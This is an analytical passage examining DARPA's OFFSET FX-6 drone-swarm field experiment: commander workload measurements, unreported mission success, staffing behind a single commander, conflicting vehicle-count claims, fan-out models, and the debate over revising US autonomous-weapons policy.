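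Other evidence is more favourable. Before releasing a plan for 125 virtual vehicles on 17 November, Commander 2 recognised that the radio network had reconnected and that the plan might also launch real drones, and waited for confirmation that it would not. Commander 1 thought that tools added to I3 during the exercise had improved awareness.

These episodes don't give an error rate, because most come from the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, two of which they selected for high workload. Awareness may have been better on quieter shifts, or it may have been worse without anyone noticing.

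### Did the swarm complete its missions?

In their abstract, Adams and colleagues write that the commander "was able to successfully complete the missions". Elsewhere they claim more narrowly that one person can supervise a swarm to complete "mission relevant tasks" and can deploy and supervise 100 robots. The logs support the deployment claim well, at least when virtual vehicles count towards the total. The study offers no comparable data on completed missions. It does not report how many tags the swarm found, how many threats it neutralised or on which shifts it secured the high-value target.

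The detailed accounts do not establish mission success either. Commander 2 felt that the swarm had performed well on 16 November and that the team had achieved its major goal. But that goal was a high level of activity for the visitors. The team sent out 74 of the 91 real vehicles, but that number does not show what the swarm found or secured.

The network failures and falling drones on Commander 2's 17 November shift left the real vehicles little time for the mission. On the afternoon of 18 November, Commander 2 ordered five drones to neutralise a fortified target that required several vehicles at once, but only one took off. Commander 2 was still working on the target in the last minutes of the shift, and the study does not report whether the attempt succeeded. None of these three accounts includes the capture of a high-value target, though the swarm may well have completed missions on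 other days.

DARPA probably had the information needed to judge this. According to its announcement *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020), the integrators received swarm data and an analysis of the scenario from DARPA's experimentation team after each run at FX-4 and used them to improve their next attempts. The announcement included no scores.

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) has no scores for FX-6 either. The advances it lists are the combined use of more than 300 platforms from both teams, virtual vehicles operating beside real ones, and immersive interfaces. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* describes robots deployed to map the site and identify a high-value target, but this was the scenario's aim, not a result. C4ISRNET's report that one operator "successfully"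 controlled Raytheon's swarm does not establish that the swarm completed its mission.

The organisers had placed 1,901 tags, so they could have reported what share the swarm found, how long it took and how many vehicles it lost for each threat it neutralised. No such figures appear to be public. Without them, nobody can compare the swarm's performance with that of a smaller swarm or a team of people doing the same search.

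### Targets that required no judgement

The score did not measure one of the hardest parts of a real mission, deciding whom or what to use force against. The robots looked up each tag in a list, so once a robot had read a tag correctly, the commander had no reason to doubt what its icon stood for.

Recognition of real people and objects would be much less certain. A system that classified 95% of 1,901 objects correctly would mislabel about 95, and the commander would not know which ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more errors, or displaying the system's confidence in each identification, might increase the commander's workload.

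US policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems", requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also do so with appropriate care. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it probably did not cover the OFFSET robots, whose payloads were simulated. It would cover an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system built from the same technology.

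Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides. This makes it hard to tell whether a system like CCAST's would comply. One reading might let a commander approve a plan for a whole district in advance, while a stricter one would require a separate decision about each target.

The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives it as early September. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has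 issued the new version.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. No analyst appears to have cited the OFFSET workload results in this debate, although those results bear on how much judgement one operator has time to exercise.

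At one point on 16 November, Commander 2 was issuing a tactic roughly every four seconds. Four seconds may be enough time to send drones to survey buildings, but probably not to study an uncertain image and decide whether the person in it is a lawful target. An armed system could let commanders decide separately, and more slowly, on the few orders that involve force. The FX-6 commanders never had to make such decisions, so nobody measured how long they would take or what would happen to the rest of the swarm while a commander made them.

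## How many people stood behind one commander

On most shifts, one person issued all of CCAST's orders to the swarm, but running it took a team. While Commander 2 was issuing orders every few seconds on 16 November, other people were changing batteries, reviving drones and watching for accidents. The workload measurements cover only the commander's work.

DARPA always planned for more than one person to run the swarm. Even the ideal arrangement Timothy Chung described to the U.S. Army had two people, "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander".

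### The people around CCAST's commander

Before each shift, team members carried the vehicles to the launch area while the commander set up I3. Another person set up the dispatcher and checked its link to the radio base station. That person worked in a different part of the command centre, too far from the commander to talk directly.

During the shift, safety spotters stood in the town, a crew looked after the vehicles and changed their batteries, and the mobile medic revived neutralised drones. They all kept in touch by walkie-talkie. According to Adams and colleagues, the experimenter, who measured the commander's workload and shared a table with the commander, passed on the messages that needed the commander's response and told the crew when the commander was about to launch. This help therefore reduced the workload being measured. Nobody measured by how much, but a commander who had to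 follow the radio directly would probably have had to listen and talk more.

The commander also had help deciding what to do from the team member who chose plans and tactics, and sometimes from the team leader. At other times the commander decided alone how to react to what the swarm had found. Adams and colleagues do not report how the decisions were divided, so it is unclear how much of the measured workload came from planning and how much from carrying out someone else's plan.

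Adams and colleagues do not say how many people were in the crew, but it had to be large to keep up with battery changes. The swarm on 16 November had 81 drones. If all of them had flown continuously on batteries that lasted 20 minutes, the crew would have had to fit about 240 fresh batteries an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The real number was lower because many drones sat on the ground for long periods. Still, doubling the number of drones in the air doubles the number of battery changes, even if the commander gives no more orders.

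### Northrop Grumman's division of labour

Northrop Grumman's team split the work into five roles, which it developed over the course of the exercises. Taranta and colleagues write that each role carries as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. This was the team's own judgement, and they report no workload measurements to support it.

The swarm commander set the objectives, planned how to meet them and changed the plan as the mission developed. The commander watched the swarm on a screen but did not give it commands directly, much as a platoon or company leader might use the system. The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, reported what the swarm had found and suggested what to do next. If a single robot needed attention, the operator could pass the problem to the swarm health engineer, who monitored the network and each vehicle's condition and could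 log in to a robot remotely to repair its software. A field operations officer was responsible for safety and logistics and led the field support crew.

| Job | Northrop Grumman | CCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the swarm should do | Swarm commander | Another team member or the swarm commander |
| Enter the orders | Swarm operator | Swarm commander |
| Find out why a vehicle is not responding | Swarm health engineer | Often the swarm commander, with help from the team |
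| Keep the network running | Swarm health engineer and a radio specialist | Other team members |
| Coordinate the field crew | Field operations officer | No named equivalent |
| Launch, recover and repair vehicles | Field support | Field crew, often with help from the off-shift commander |

CCAST's swarm commander therefore did the work of Northrop Grumman's operator and some of the work of that team's commander and health engineer. A health engineer might have prevented some of the workload peaks that came while Commander 2 was diagnosing faults. But the commander would have had to explain each problem and wait for an answer, and the CCAST commanders already found conversation a burden. Neither team compared the two arrangements.

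At FX-6, four people filled Northrop Grumman's main roles, one in each. Eight or nine more worked in field support, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. That makes 13 or 14 people for a swarm of up to 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues instead give a ratio of more than 150 vehicles to one operator. That ratio is a reasonable measure of how well the interface works, but an army deciding whether to adopt the system would also need to count the other dozen or so people.

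In the Army's article, John Watson, the head of Fort Campbell's training division, similarly estimated that scouting the site would take more than a company of soldiers, but that one soldier could do it with a fully developed swarm. A company typically has 100 to 200 soldiers, so a team of 14 would still require far fewer people if the swarm could do the job equally well.

Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures. They attribute the field operations officer's role partly to the drones' short battery life and the exercises' safety rules. Sentien Robotics' trailer, which can handle up to 80 drones according to DARPA, could take over much of the battery work. But it has only two launch and landing pads, which Taranta and colleagues warn would become congested if many drones had to leave at once. That makes it a poor fit for the mass launches CCAST used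 at the start of its shifts.

### Drawing orders instead of choosing them from menus

Northrop Grumman's operator used a mouse to draw orders on a 3D map of the town. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes this system and a second one that used an augmented reality headset, which adds graphics to the wearer's view of the real world.

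The operator ordered each tactic by drawing its symbol on the map. A circle, for example, ordered a scan of an area from above. The software replaced the circle with an icon that the operator could drag elsewhere or click on to change settings such as altitude. The operator could restrict an order to certain robots by drawing a loop around them, and could build a mission plan by drawing lines between icons to make one tactic follow another. In one opening plan at FX-6, three fixed-wing aircraft left first, quadcopters followed a minute later to scan three areas, and ground vehicles left a minute after that. The plan sent out every available vehicle, and Taranta and colleagues count nine tactics and 14 drawn areas, routes and other markings in it.

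The map also showed which information was out of date. Places that no robot had seen were dark, and recently seen places were in full colour, which faded to magenta over 20 minutes. This helps because a street that a commander remembers as clear at the start of a shift may not be clear an hour later.

The augmented-reality system was for someone on the ground. Its wearer could see markers for drones hidden behind buildings and a small map that appeared to rest on the left hand. The wearer could give orders by drawing in the air, or by pinching thumb and finger to select a building and then speaking the name of a tactic. At FX-4, a cable connected the headset to the command post and its wearer could only watch. By FX-6, the wearer carried a radio and could walk around the town and send orders to the swarm. In one case, this field operator noticed that the swarm had barely covered one building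 and sent idle robots to scan it.

Northrop Grumman's swarm therefore sometimes took orders from two people, although the published claim is about a single operator. Taranta and colleagues do not list the field operator among the roles for FX-6, so the count of 13 or 14 people may be one too low.

About 15 visitors tried the interfaces at FX-4 and about 30 at FX-6, including soldiers and researchers from outside the team. Williamson and colleagues collected their comments but did not measure workload, errors or the time needed to give an order, so the comments do not establish their conclusion that the map system works with "minimal cognitive load". Visitors liked seeing through buildings and found it easy to catch up on a mission, but some struggled to remember the symbols or see the display in sunlight, and one liked the interface "when it works".

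The biggest problem was that the software often failed to recognise the visitors' drawings, though it nearly always recognised those of the regular operators, whose handwriting it had been trained on. In earlier tests, the same method had identified 95% of flat drawings by people whose drawings it had not been trained on. Williamson and colleagues did not count the failures in the field, but visitors found the system stressful and commonly asked for buttons instead. The researchers rejected this because buttons for so many commands would clutter the screen or require complicated menus. They propose loading examples of each operator's drawings before a mission. This could well solve the recognition problem, but they did not try it with the visitors, and it would not help people remember the symbols.

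Taranta and colleagues report that, with its regular operators, the swarm detected about 600 artefacts (the tagged objects and people in the scenario) in the first 20 minutes of a run with 100 vehicles. That is nearly a third of the 1,901 tags, if each detection was of a different tag. At FX-4, according to Williamson and colleagues, the team had found only about 20%. The improvement cannot be credited to the interface alone, because the team had also fixed serious radio problems and brought more robots.

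The two papers differ on how many vehicles the operator handled. Taranta and colleagues report that the team used 174 at once by the end of FX-6, while Williamson and colleagues write that a normal run started with 60 and that field stress tests approached 100. The 174 may include vehicles that were switched on and ready but had not left the launch area. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a "small team" can command a large swarm, which describes what happened better than "one operator" does.

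### Two swarms on one site

On 15 November, DARPA surprised both teams by announcing that they would operate at the same time, because it wanted to deploy the largest swarm ever. The teams had three joint shifts, one on the afternoon of 17 November and two on the 18th. CCAST took the southern half of the town, nearest its command post, and Northrop Grumman took the northern half.

CCAST's commanders could see the other team's vehicles in I3, but only as simplified symbols that showed no tactic or payload and a battery level of either zero or 100%. Commander 2 largely ignored them and did not recall that sharing the site affected workload. Commander 1 also found it easy to keep the swarms apart. But the extra data slowed I3 down, so it took longer to respond to the controllers. Adams and colleagues expect that workload would have been higher if the two swarms had mixed, because the commanders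 would have had to pick out their own vehicles.

In the last joint shift, CCAST deployed 140 real vehicles and Northrop Grumman 181, or 321 in total. This fits DARPA's description of "combined collaborative operations" with more than 300 platforms. But the teams had no direct communication and worked in separate areas, so they operated more like two swarms than one swarm of 321. If Northrop Grumman kept to its usual roles, four people were in command: Northrop Grumman's commander and operator, and CCAST's two commanders.

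### Two commanders on 18 November

CCAST's commanders had talked for years about running the swarm together, and they did so on this last shift. They set up I3 stations on opposite sides of a room. Commander 1 took the western part of CCAST's area, while Commander 2 took the eastern part and was responsible for the mission plan. Only Commander 1 wore sensors.

The team had 30 real ground vehicles and 110 real drones, and later added 10 virtual ground vehicles and 40 virtual drones. Adams and colleagues mention 50 virtual drones in one place, but 40 fits their total of 190 vehicles. The shift began half an hour late, at 14:00, and had problems soon after.

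| Time | What was happening | Commander 1's estimated workload |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Commander 2 was launching the first part of the plan, intended to send out the ground vehicles | 34 |
| 14:10 | Both commanders were replacing the plan's surveys with their own orders, and some drones were failing to launch | 52 |
| 14:20 | Commander 2 was loading the plan again | 36 |
| 14:30 | Commander 1 had little to do | 35 |
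| 14:40 | The commanders had been unable to reach the vehicles for about five minutes | 34 |
| 14:50 | The network was restarting again, and the commanders were switching to virtual vehicles | 52 |
| 15:00 | Commander 1's display was stuttering, and the network needed another restart | 44 |
| 15:10 | Both commanders were giving orders to virtual vehicles | 49 |
| 15:20 | Both commanders were using real vehicles again | 37 |
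| 15:25 | Both commanders were sending vehicles to the east side | 49 |

The stuttering stopped when Commander 1 restarted the screen-recording software, so some of the workload around 15:00 may have come from recording the shift. Near the end, the commanders were no longer working in separate parts of the site. Commander 2 was still trying to neutralise the fortified target in the east while Commander 1 sent ten drones to survey two buildings, and they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

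Commander 1's estimated workload peaked at 58.4, just below the overload threshold. Afterwards, Commander 1 said that sharing command had lowered the workload because Commander 2 could be trusted to look after the east side. Commander 2 said that sharing command had raised the workload, with more talking in the room and the need to warn Commander 1 about orders that might conflict.

There is only weak evidence for Adams and colleagues' suggestion that having two commanders and a clear boundary reduced Commander 1's workload. Commander 1's estimated workload averaged 42.2 during the shared shift, slightly higher than the 41.7 from the previous afternoon, when Commander 1 worked alone with only 31 vehicles. Commander 1's own workload ratings averaged 37.5, marginally the highest of all seven measured shifts, and seven of the ten stress ratings were 4 or 5 out of 7. The larger swarm and repeated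 network failures could have hidden a benefit from sharing, but there was no comparable shift with one commander to test this. Some of the work may also have moved to Commander 2, whose workload nobody measured.

For the same reasons, we cannot tell from the shift how many vehicles one commander can handle, even though CCAST never deployed more real vehicles. The two commanders deployed 110 different vehicles between them. An even split would be 55 each, but the log does not record the actual split. The 16 November shift is much better evidence of what one commander can handle, because Commander 2 alone deployed 103 different vehicles.

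## Did workload rise with the number of vehicles?

The commanders at FX-6 tended to give higher workload ratings when the swarm was larger, but the sensor estimates hardly changed. Neither result is conclusive, because nobody varied the number of vehicles while keeping everything else the same. The earlier exercises can't establish a trend either, because they produced no sensor data and the site, mission and equipment changed each time. The only available comparison is between twelve shifts in one week of November 2021.

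### Twelve shifts, from small swarms to large

The table sorts each commander's shifts roughly by swarm size. It is a recalculation based on several tables from Adams and colleagues. The vehicle counts come from the briefings before each shift, so they include vehicles that never left the launch area. A slash separates counts for different parts of a shift.

| Commander | Shift | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Sensor estimate | Share in overload | Rated workload | Rated visual workload |
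|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 Nov, 15:00 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22.1 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 17 Nov, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 11 Nov, 13:00 (hotel) | 0 | 80 | 45.3 | 0.9% | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 11 Nov, 18:00 (hotel) | 0 | 17/93 | 44.2 | 0% | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 13 Nov, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35.2 | 42.3 |
| 1 | 14 Nov, 08:00 | 86 | unclear | 43.1 | 0.5% | 37.2 | 43.2 |
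| 1 (shared) | 18 Nov, 13:30 | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 11 Nov, 16:30 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 47.7 | 0% | 28.1 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 18 Nov, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 12 Nov, 08:30 | 54 | 25 | 48.7 | 3.3% | 36.6 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 16 Nov, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% | 43.9 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 17 Nov, 12:00 | 118/0/0/81 | 0/30/125/30 | 50.3 | 6.1% | 32.7 | 32.6 |

Some of the published counts don't add up. For 14 November, the study gives a total of 93 real vehicles, but its counts of drones and ground vehicles sum to 86. It also gives totals of 118 and 80 virtual vehicles for that shift without a breakdown. For 12 November, the printed total is 55 but should be 54.

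Commander 1's highest sensor average, 51.9, came from a shift with only 26 vehicles, all virtual. Six days later, with 31 real vehicles, the same commander averaged 41.7. Two shifts with nearly equal swarms can differ by ten points, so a modest effect of swarm size would be impossible to see. Commander 1's other averages were all between 42 and 46 and did not rise with swarm size, although a second commander shared the work in the shift with the largest swarm.

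Commander 2's averages look more like a trend, rising from 47.7 with 26 vehicles to 50.5 with 121, but most of that rise came from the half hour when DARPA's visitors were watching. After they left, the average fell to 48.9, even though the team added 30 virtual vehicles. If that figure replaces the whole shift's average, Commander 2's estimated workload rises by just over one point as the swarm grows more than fourfold, from 47.7 with 26 vehicles to 48.4 with 27, 48.7 with 79 and 48.9 with 121.

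The share of time in overload rose more clearly, from 0% to 2.3%, then 3.3%, and then 4.7% after the visitors had left. However, without the doubtful spell at 10:43, the last figure would be 1.2%.

These numbers make it unlikely that the commander's effort grew in proportion to the number of vehicles. If the commander had needed to manage each vehicle separately, workload would almost certainly have changed more between 26 and 121 vehicles. But the estimates could have missed a smaller increase because they used a fixed value for visual workload. That component is the most likely to grow with the swarm, since the commander has more symbols to look at.

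The commanders' ratings of their visual workload rose with the size of the swarm. Commander 2's average rating went from 17.7 with 26 vehicles to 42.3 with 121, or from about 2 to 3.5 on the original seven-point scale. Commander 1's went from 23.2 with 26 vehicles to 42.3 with 94. It was slightly lower in the shared shift, when someone else looked after half of the area. Cognitive ratings followed much the same pattern. Auditory ratings did not, which suggests that the commanders weren't just rating everything higher when the swarm was large.

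Chance is unlikely to explain such an orderly pattern, but other things changed with swarm size. The smallest swarms flew either as simulations in the hotel or after the visitors' day, when the pressure had eased. Most of the large ones flew in long, tiring field shifts. The commanders also knew how many vehicles they had and may have expected a larger swarm to be harder.

Two of the hotel sessions come closest to a controlled comparison. Commander 1 directed 80 virtual vehicles at 13:00 and 26 at 15:00, in the same room on the same afternoon. Commander 1 rated the workload higher with the larger swarm (28.1 against 22.1), but the sensor estimate was lower (45.3 against 51.9). Neither measure is reliable enough here to be trusted over the other. Commander 1 gave only a few ratings in each session and reported much more stress in the first, while the sensor estimates used no speech data and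 no real noise readings.

CCAST could have run a better test in simulation, since its software supported 250 virtual vehicles. A commander could have repeated one mission with 25, 50, 100 and 200 vehicles, running each number several times and in random order. The simulator would have needed to include breakdowns, which took up much of the commanders' attention in the field.

### What "100 vehicles" means

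Adams and colleagues say at the start of their paper that one person can supervise 100 robots. Their best evidence is that Commander 2 deployed 103 different vehicles on 16 November, after the visitors had left. Between 73 and 91 of these were real, since 91 real and 30 virtual vehicles were available.

The vehicles were probably not all moving at once. The figure covers different vehicles deployed over almost an hour and a half, far longer than a drone's battery lasted. All the vehicles were virtual in the clearest case of more than 100 having tasks at once, which came between 13:10 and 13:18 the next day.

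CCAST planned to use more than 100 real vehicles on two other occasions. Network trouble kept it from launching the 118 planned for 17 November, and two commanders shared the 140 available on the afternoon of 18 November. The published shift data therefore contain no case of one CCAST commander deploying 100 real vehicles.

Virtual vehicles don't have the traffic jams or hardware faults that real ones do, so a swarm of 103 vehicles that includes 20 virtual ones is easier to run than a swarm of 103 real ones.

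C4ISRNET and Popular Science reported a larger number, saying that one operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles. DefenseMirror's *Raytheon Swarming Tech Enables One Person to Operate Over a Hundred Drones* (2022) gave the same figures on 11 January. The figures appear to come from Raytheon's own announcement, which Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution* (2022) reproduces, so the four reports probably all repeat a single claim.

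None of the fourteen shifts in the study's vehicle table has 130 real vehicles. The 30 simulated vehicles match the plans for 15 and 16 November and parts of 17 November, but the teams had 81 to 91 real vehicles available at those times. Raytheon may have counted a shift that is missing from the table, since CCAST completed twenty shifts in all, or counted vehicles differently. In its announcement, Raytheon did not identify the shift or explain what it meant by "controlled".

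The breakdown is clearer for Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles, which Taranta and colleagues count as 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. This mix was easier to supervise than 174 drones would have been, because a rover can wait in place for a long time, while a hovering drone soon needs a new battery.

| Number | What it includes | People giving orders |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Real CCAST vehicles sent out during the visit on 16 November | 1 |
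| 103 | Different CCAST vehicles, real and virtual, deployed later that morning | 1 |
| 110 | Different CCAST vehicles deployed on the afternoon of 18 November | 2 |
| 160 | Raytheon's 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles, with no shift given | 1 |
| 174 | Northrop Grumman's vehicles in use at once | 1 operator, directed by a commander |
| 226 | Vehicles connected to the CCAST commander's interface, including idle ones | 1 |
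| Over 300 | Both teams' vehicles combined, as DARPA counts them | At least 2 |

Before the exercise, Roque reported a higher goal in *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November*: each team would try to have a single operator control more than 200 vehicles. The U.S. Army's article mentions hundreds of drones at once, but as something the technology could one day allow.

### Fan-out, for single robots and for groups

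The fan-out formula shows why one person could not run 100 robots one at a time. If a drone can survey buildings alone for ten minutes (the neglect time) and its next order takes 30 seconds to prepare (the interaction time), the fan-out is (600 + 30)/30, or 21. The person spends 30 seconds on each of the 21 drones and gets back to the first just as it needs a new order.

Each drone in this example takes up 1/21 of the person's time, or about 5%. Researchers call this share robot attention demand, and *Plan or not* (2014) notes that it is often used as an indicator of mental workload. In that paper's rescue task, fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that could not make its own plans and 2.30 for one that could. A single robot therefore took up about 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it.

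Other experiments produced higher numbers, but none near 100. Taranta and colleagues cite research in which one person could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people told simulated robots where to search, and performance levelled off at about eight robots. The results range from fewer than two robots to twelve because the robots, tasks and controls differed, so there is no single limit on how many robots a person can command.

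Interaction time is also harder to measure than it seems. A person has to notice that a robot needs help, remember what it was doing and decide what to do next, all before touching the controls. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, gives a way to work backwards from fan-out:

$\text{interaction time} = \dfrac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{fan-out} - 1}$

If a person can manage nine robots that each work alone for 12 minutes, the formula gives 12/8, or 1.5 minutes per robot. The person may spend only ten seconds of that time pressing buttons.

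A person can control more drones by giving orders to groups. If the same 30-second order sends five drones to survey a building, the person can still keep 21 orders going, but these now occupy 105 drones, or 210 with ten drones per order. The person does the same amount of work because it depends on the number of groups, not the number of drones.

Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues (2022) took this idea further in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*. In their game, two players try to surround and capture each other's simulated robots. A player draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should gather, and the same drawing works for 6, 12 or 24 robots. A captured robot changes sides and immediately follows its new owner's latest drawing, so players don't have to give new orders when a swarm grows or shrinks. That would have been useful at FX-6, where vehicles kept dropping out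 and coming back. But the simulated robots were points moving at different fixed heights, so they could not collide, and Meyer and colleagues do not report the players' workload.

The difficulty of some jobs grows faster than the number of vehicles. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator must switch repeatedly between them to keep the box straight, so the pair needs more attention than two vehicles working separately. CCAST's fortified targets probably posed a similar problem, because several vehicles had to be in the right positions at the same time.

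### The cost of breakdowns

Fan-out also leaves out the vehicles that stop doing what they should. A simple model adds the time that the commander spends on orders to the time spent on breakdowns:

$\text{share of time used} = \dfrac{G \times t_o}{T} + \dfrac{N \times t_b}{B}$

G is the number of groups, t_o is the time needed to prepare an order, and T is the time between orders to the same group. N is the number of vehicles, t_b is the time the commander spends on a breakdown, and B is the average time between breakdowns for each vehicle.

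In an invented example, a commander has 100 drones in ten groups. Each group needs a 30-second order every ten minutes, so orders take up 50% of the commander's time. Each drone also needs a minute of individual attention every 250 minutes on average. With 100 drones, that means one needs attention every two and a half minutes on average, which takes up another 40% of the commander's time and brings the total to 90%.

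If the swarm grows to 200 drones and each group doubles in size, orders still take up 50% of the commander's available time, but breakdowns now take up 80%, for a total of 130%. Making the drones twice as reliable would bring the total back to 90%. In this example, better orders would do little to solve the problem, because the larger swarm has more breakdowns than the commander has time to handle.

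The published FX-6 data do not include a rate of breakdowns per vehicle, so nobody can use this formula to calculate CCAST's limit. But the pattern fits what happened in the exercise. Commander 2 could send over 100 virtual vehicles across the town with workload mostly in the normal range, while a few rovers that failed to respond caused a brief overload.

Northrop Grumman's team had similar trouble. Taranta and colleagues attribute most of its difficulties to hardware errors and insufficient automation, which kept the operator from giving the swarm new orders and left robots idle. They expect better hardware and new tactics to solve these problems, and regard them as a product of the experiment rather than of normal use. More reliable robots would help, but in a real battle, damage and jammed radios would cause breakdowns that the exercises did not have.

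Both calculations also assume that demands arrive evenly, but drones that take off together tend to finish and run out of battery together. If all 21 groups in the earlier example needed new orders at the same moment, the last one would wait ten minutes. A commander can therefore be overloaded for a few minutes even if the swarm looks manageable on average.

### Watching a swarm and commanding one

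Laboratory experiments can vary the number of robots while keeping the task the same, which FX-6 could not do. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports two studies in which people watched clips of drone swarms. In the first, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

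Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to how often people correctly named the missing drone's colour. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell if the swarm grew and improved if it shrank, compared with clips in which the number stayed the same. Several participants described large increases as stressful, and one reported that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

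The number of active vehicles at FX-6 often changed by much more than eight. If the laboratory result carries over, a commander would be more likely to miss something just after the mobile medic revived a batch of drones. But CCAST's commanders knew that the medic was at work, so the increase would have surprised them less than a similar one surprised people watching clips in an unpredictable order.

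*From One to Many* (2024) found that people judged a task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer interactions. Their emotional arousal also rose with the number of robots and the length of the interaction. Robots that were present but inactive seemed to affect people's sense of time, and switching off part of the swarm did not reliably control that effect. This is a reason to record both how many vehicles a commander can see and how many are moving. At FX-6, dozens of idle vehicles could be on the display at any moment.

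Other work shows that a larger swarm is not always harder to use. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports on a large online study with simple robots without autonomy, in which performance on some tasks did not level off as the number of robots grew. Steering robots as a crowd probably avoids the limit that Olsen and Wood found when people gave each robot its own destination. The paper also notes that some earlier studies of large simulated swarms had only 5, 18 and 32 participants.

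Differences in the person's job help reconcile these results. Someone who has to notice one missing drone must try to follow all of them, so each extra drone adds work even if it behaves perfectly. A CCAST commander could leave a group alone while its survey went well, because I3 counted the vehicles and listed the tactics in progress. Experiments with short clips therefore probably exaggerate how much work a functioning drone adds, but they leave out the work of finding out why a drone has failed. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* acknowledges that software can do most of the monitoring, and that operators would then spend more of their time giving tasks and handling new problems.

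The same distinction could explain why the two measures at FX-6 differ. If a larger swarm mainly gave the commanders more to look at, their visual ratings would rise, while sensor estimates that use a fixed value for visual workload would stay nearly flat. But cognitive ratings also rose, so this can only be part of the explanation.

### When a few drones are too many

Both companies planned to take their systems to the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment in early 2022. Shane Clark told C4ISRNET that Raytheon would train active-duty operators there and ask how well the system worked for them. Their opinions would be useful because the FX-6 measurements come only from people who had helped build the system. But learning how workload depends on swarm size would also require measuring the soldiers' workload with swarms of different sizes.

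The US Air Force is now worried about overload with far fewer aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported a warning about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will accompany crewed fighters. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December that a "massive cognitive load" already overwhelms operators in real time, and that connecting all the data could make this worse. According to Trevithick, it is unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage, but past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter.

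Cropsey gave no measurements, so his warning does not contradict the FX-6 results. The jobs are also very different. A fighter pilot would have to fly an aircraft, which CCAST's commanders did not have to do, and also watch for threats and make decisions about lethal force, possibly with data arriving from many sensors.

If each drone works alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, someone with no other work could manage 21 of them, a fan-out of 21. If flying the fighter takes up 80% of the pilot's time, the pilot could manage only four. If each order also takes a full minute because it may involve the use of weapons, the pilot could manage two.
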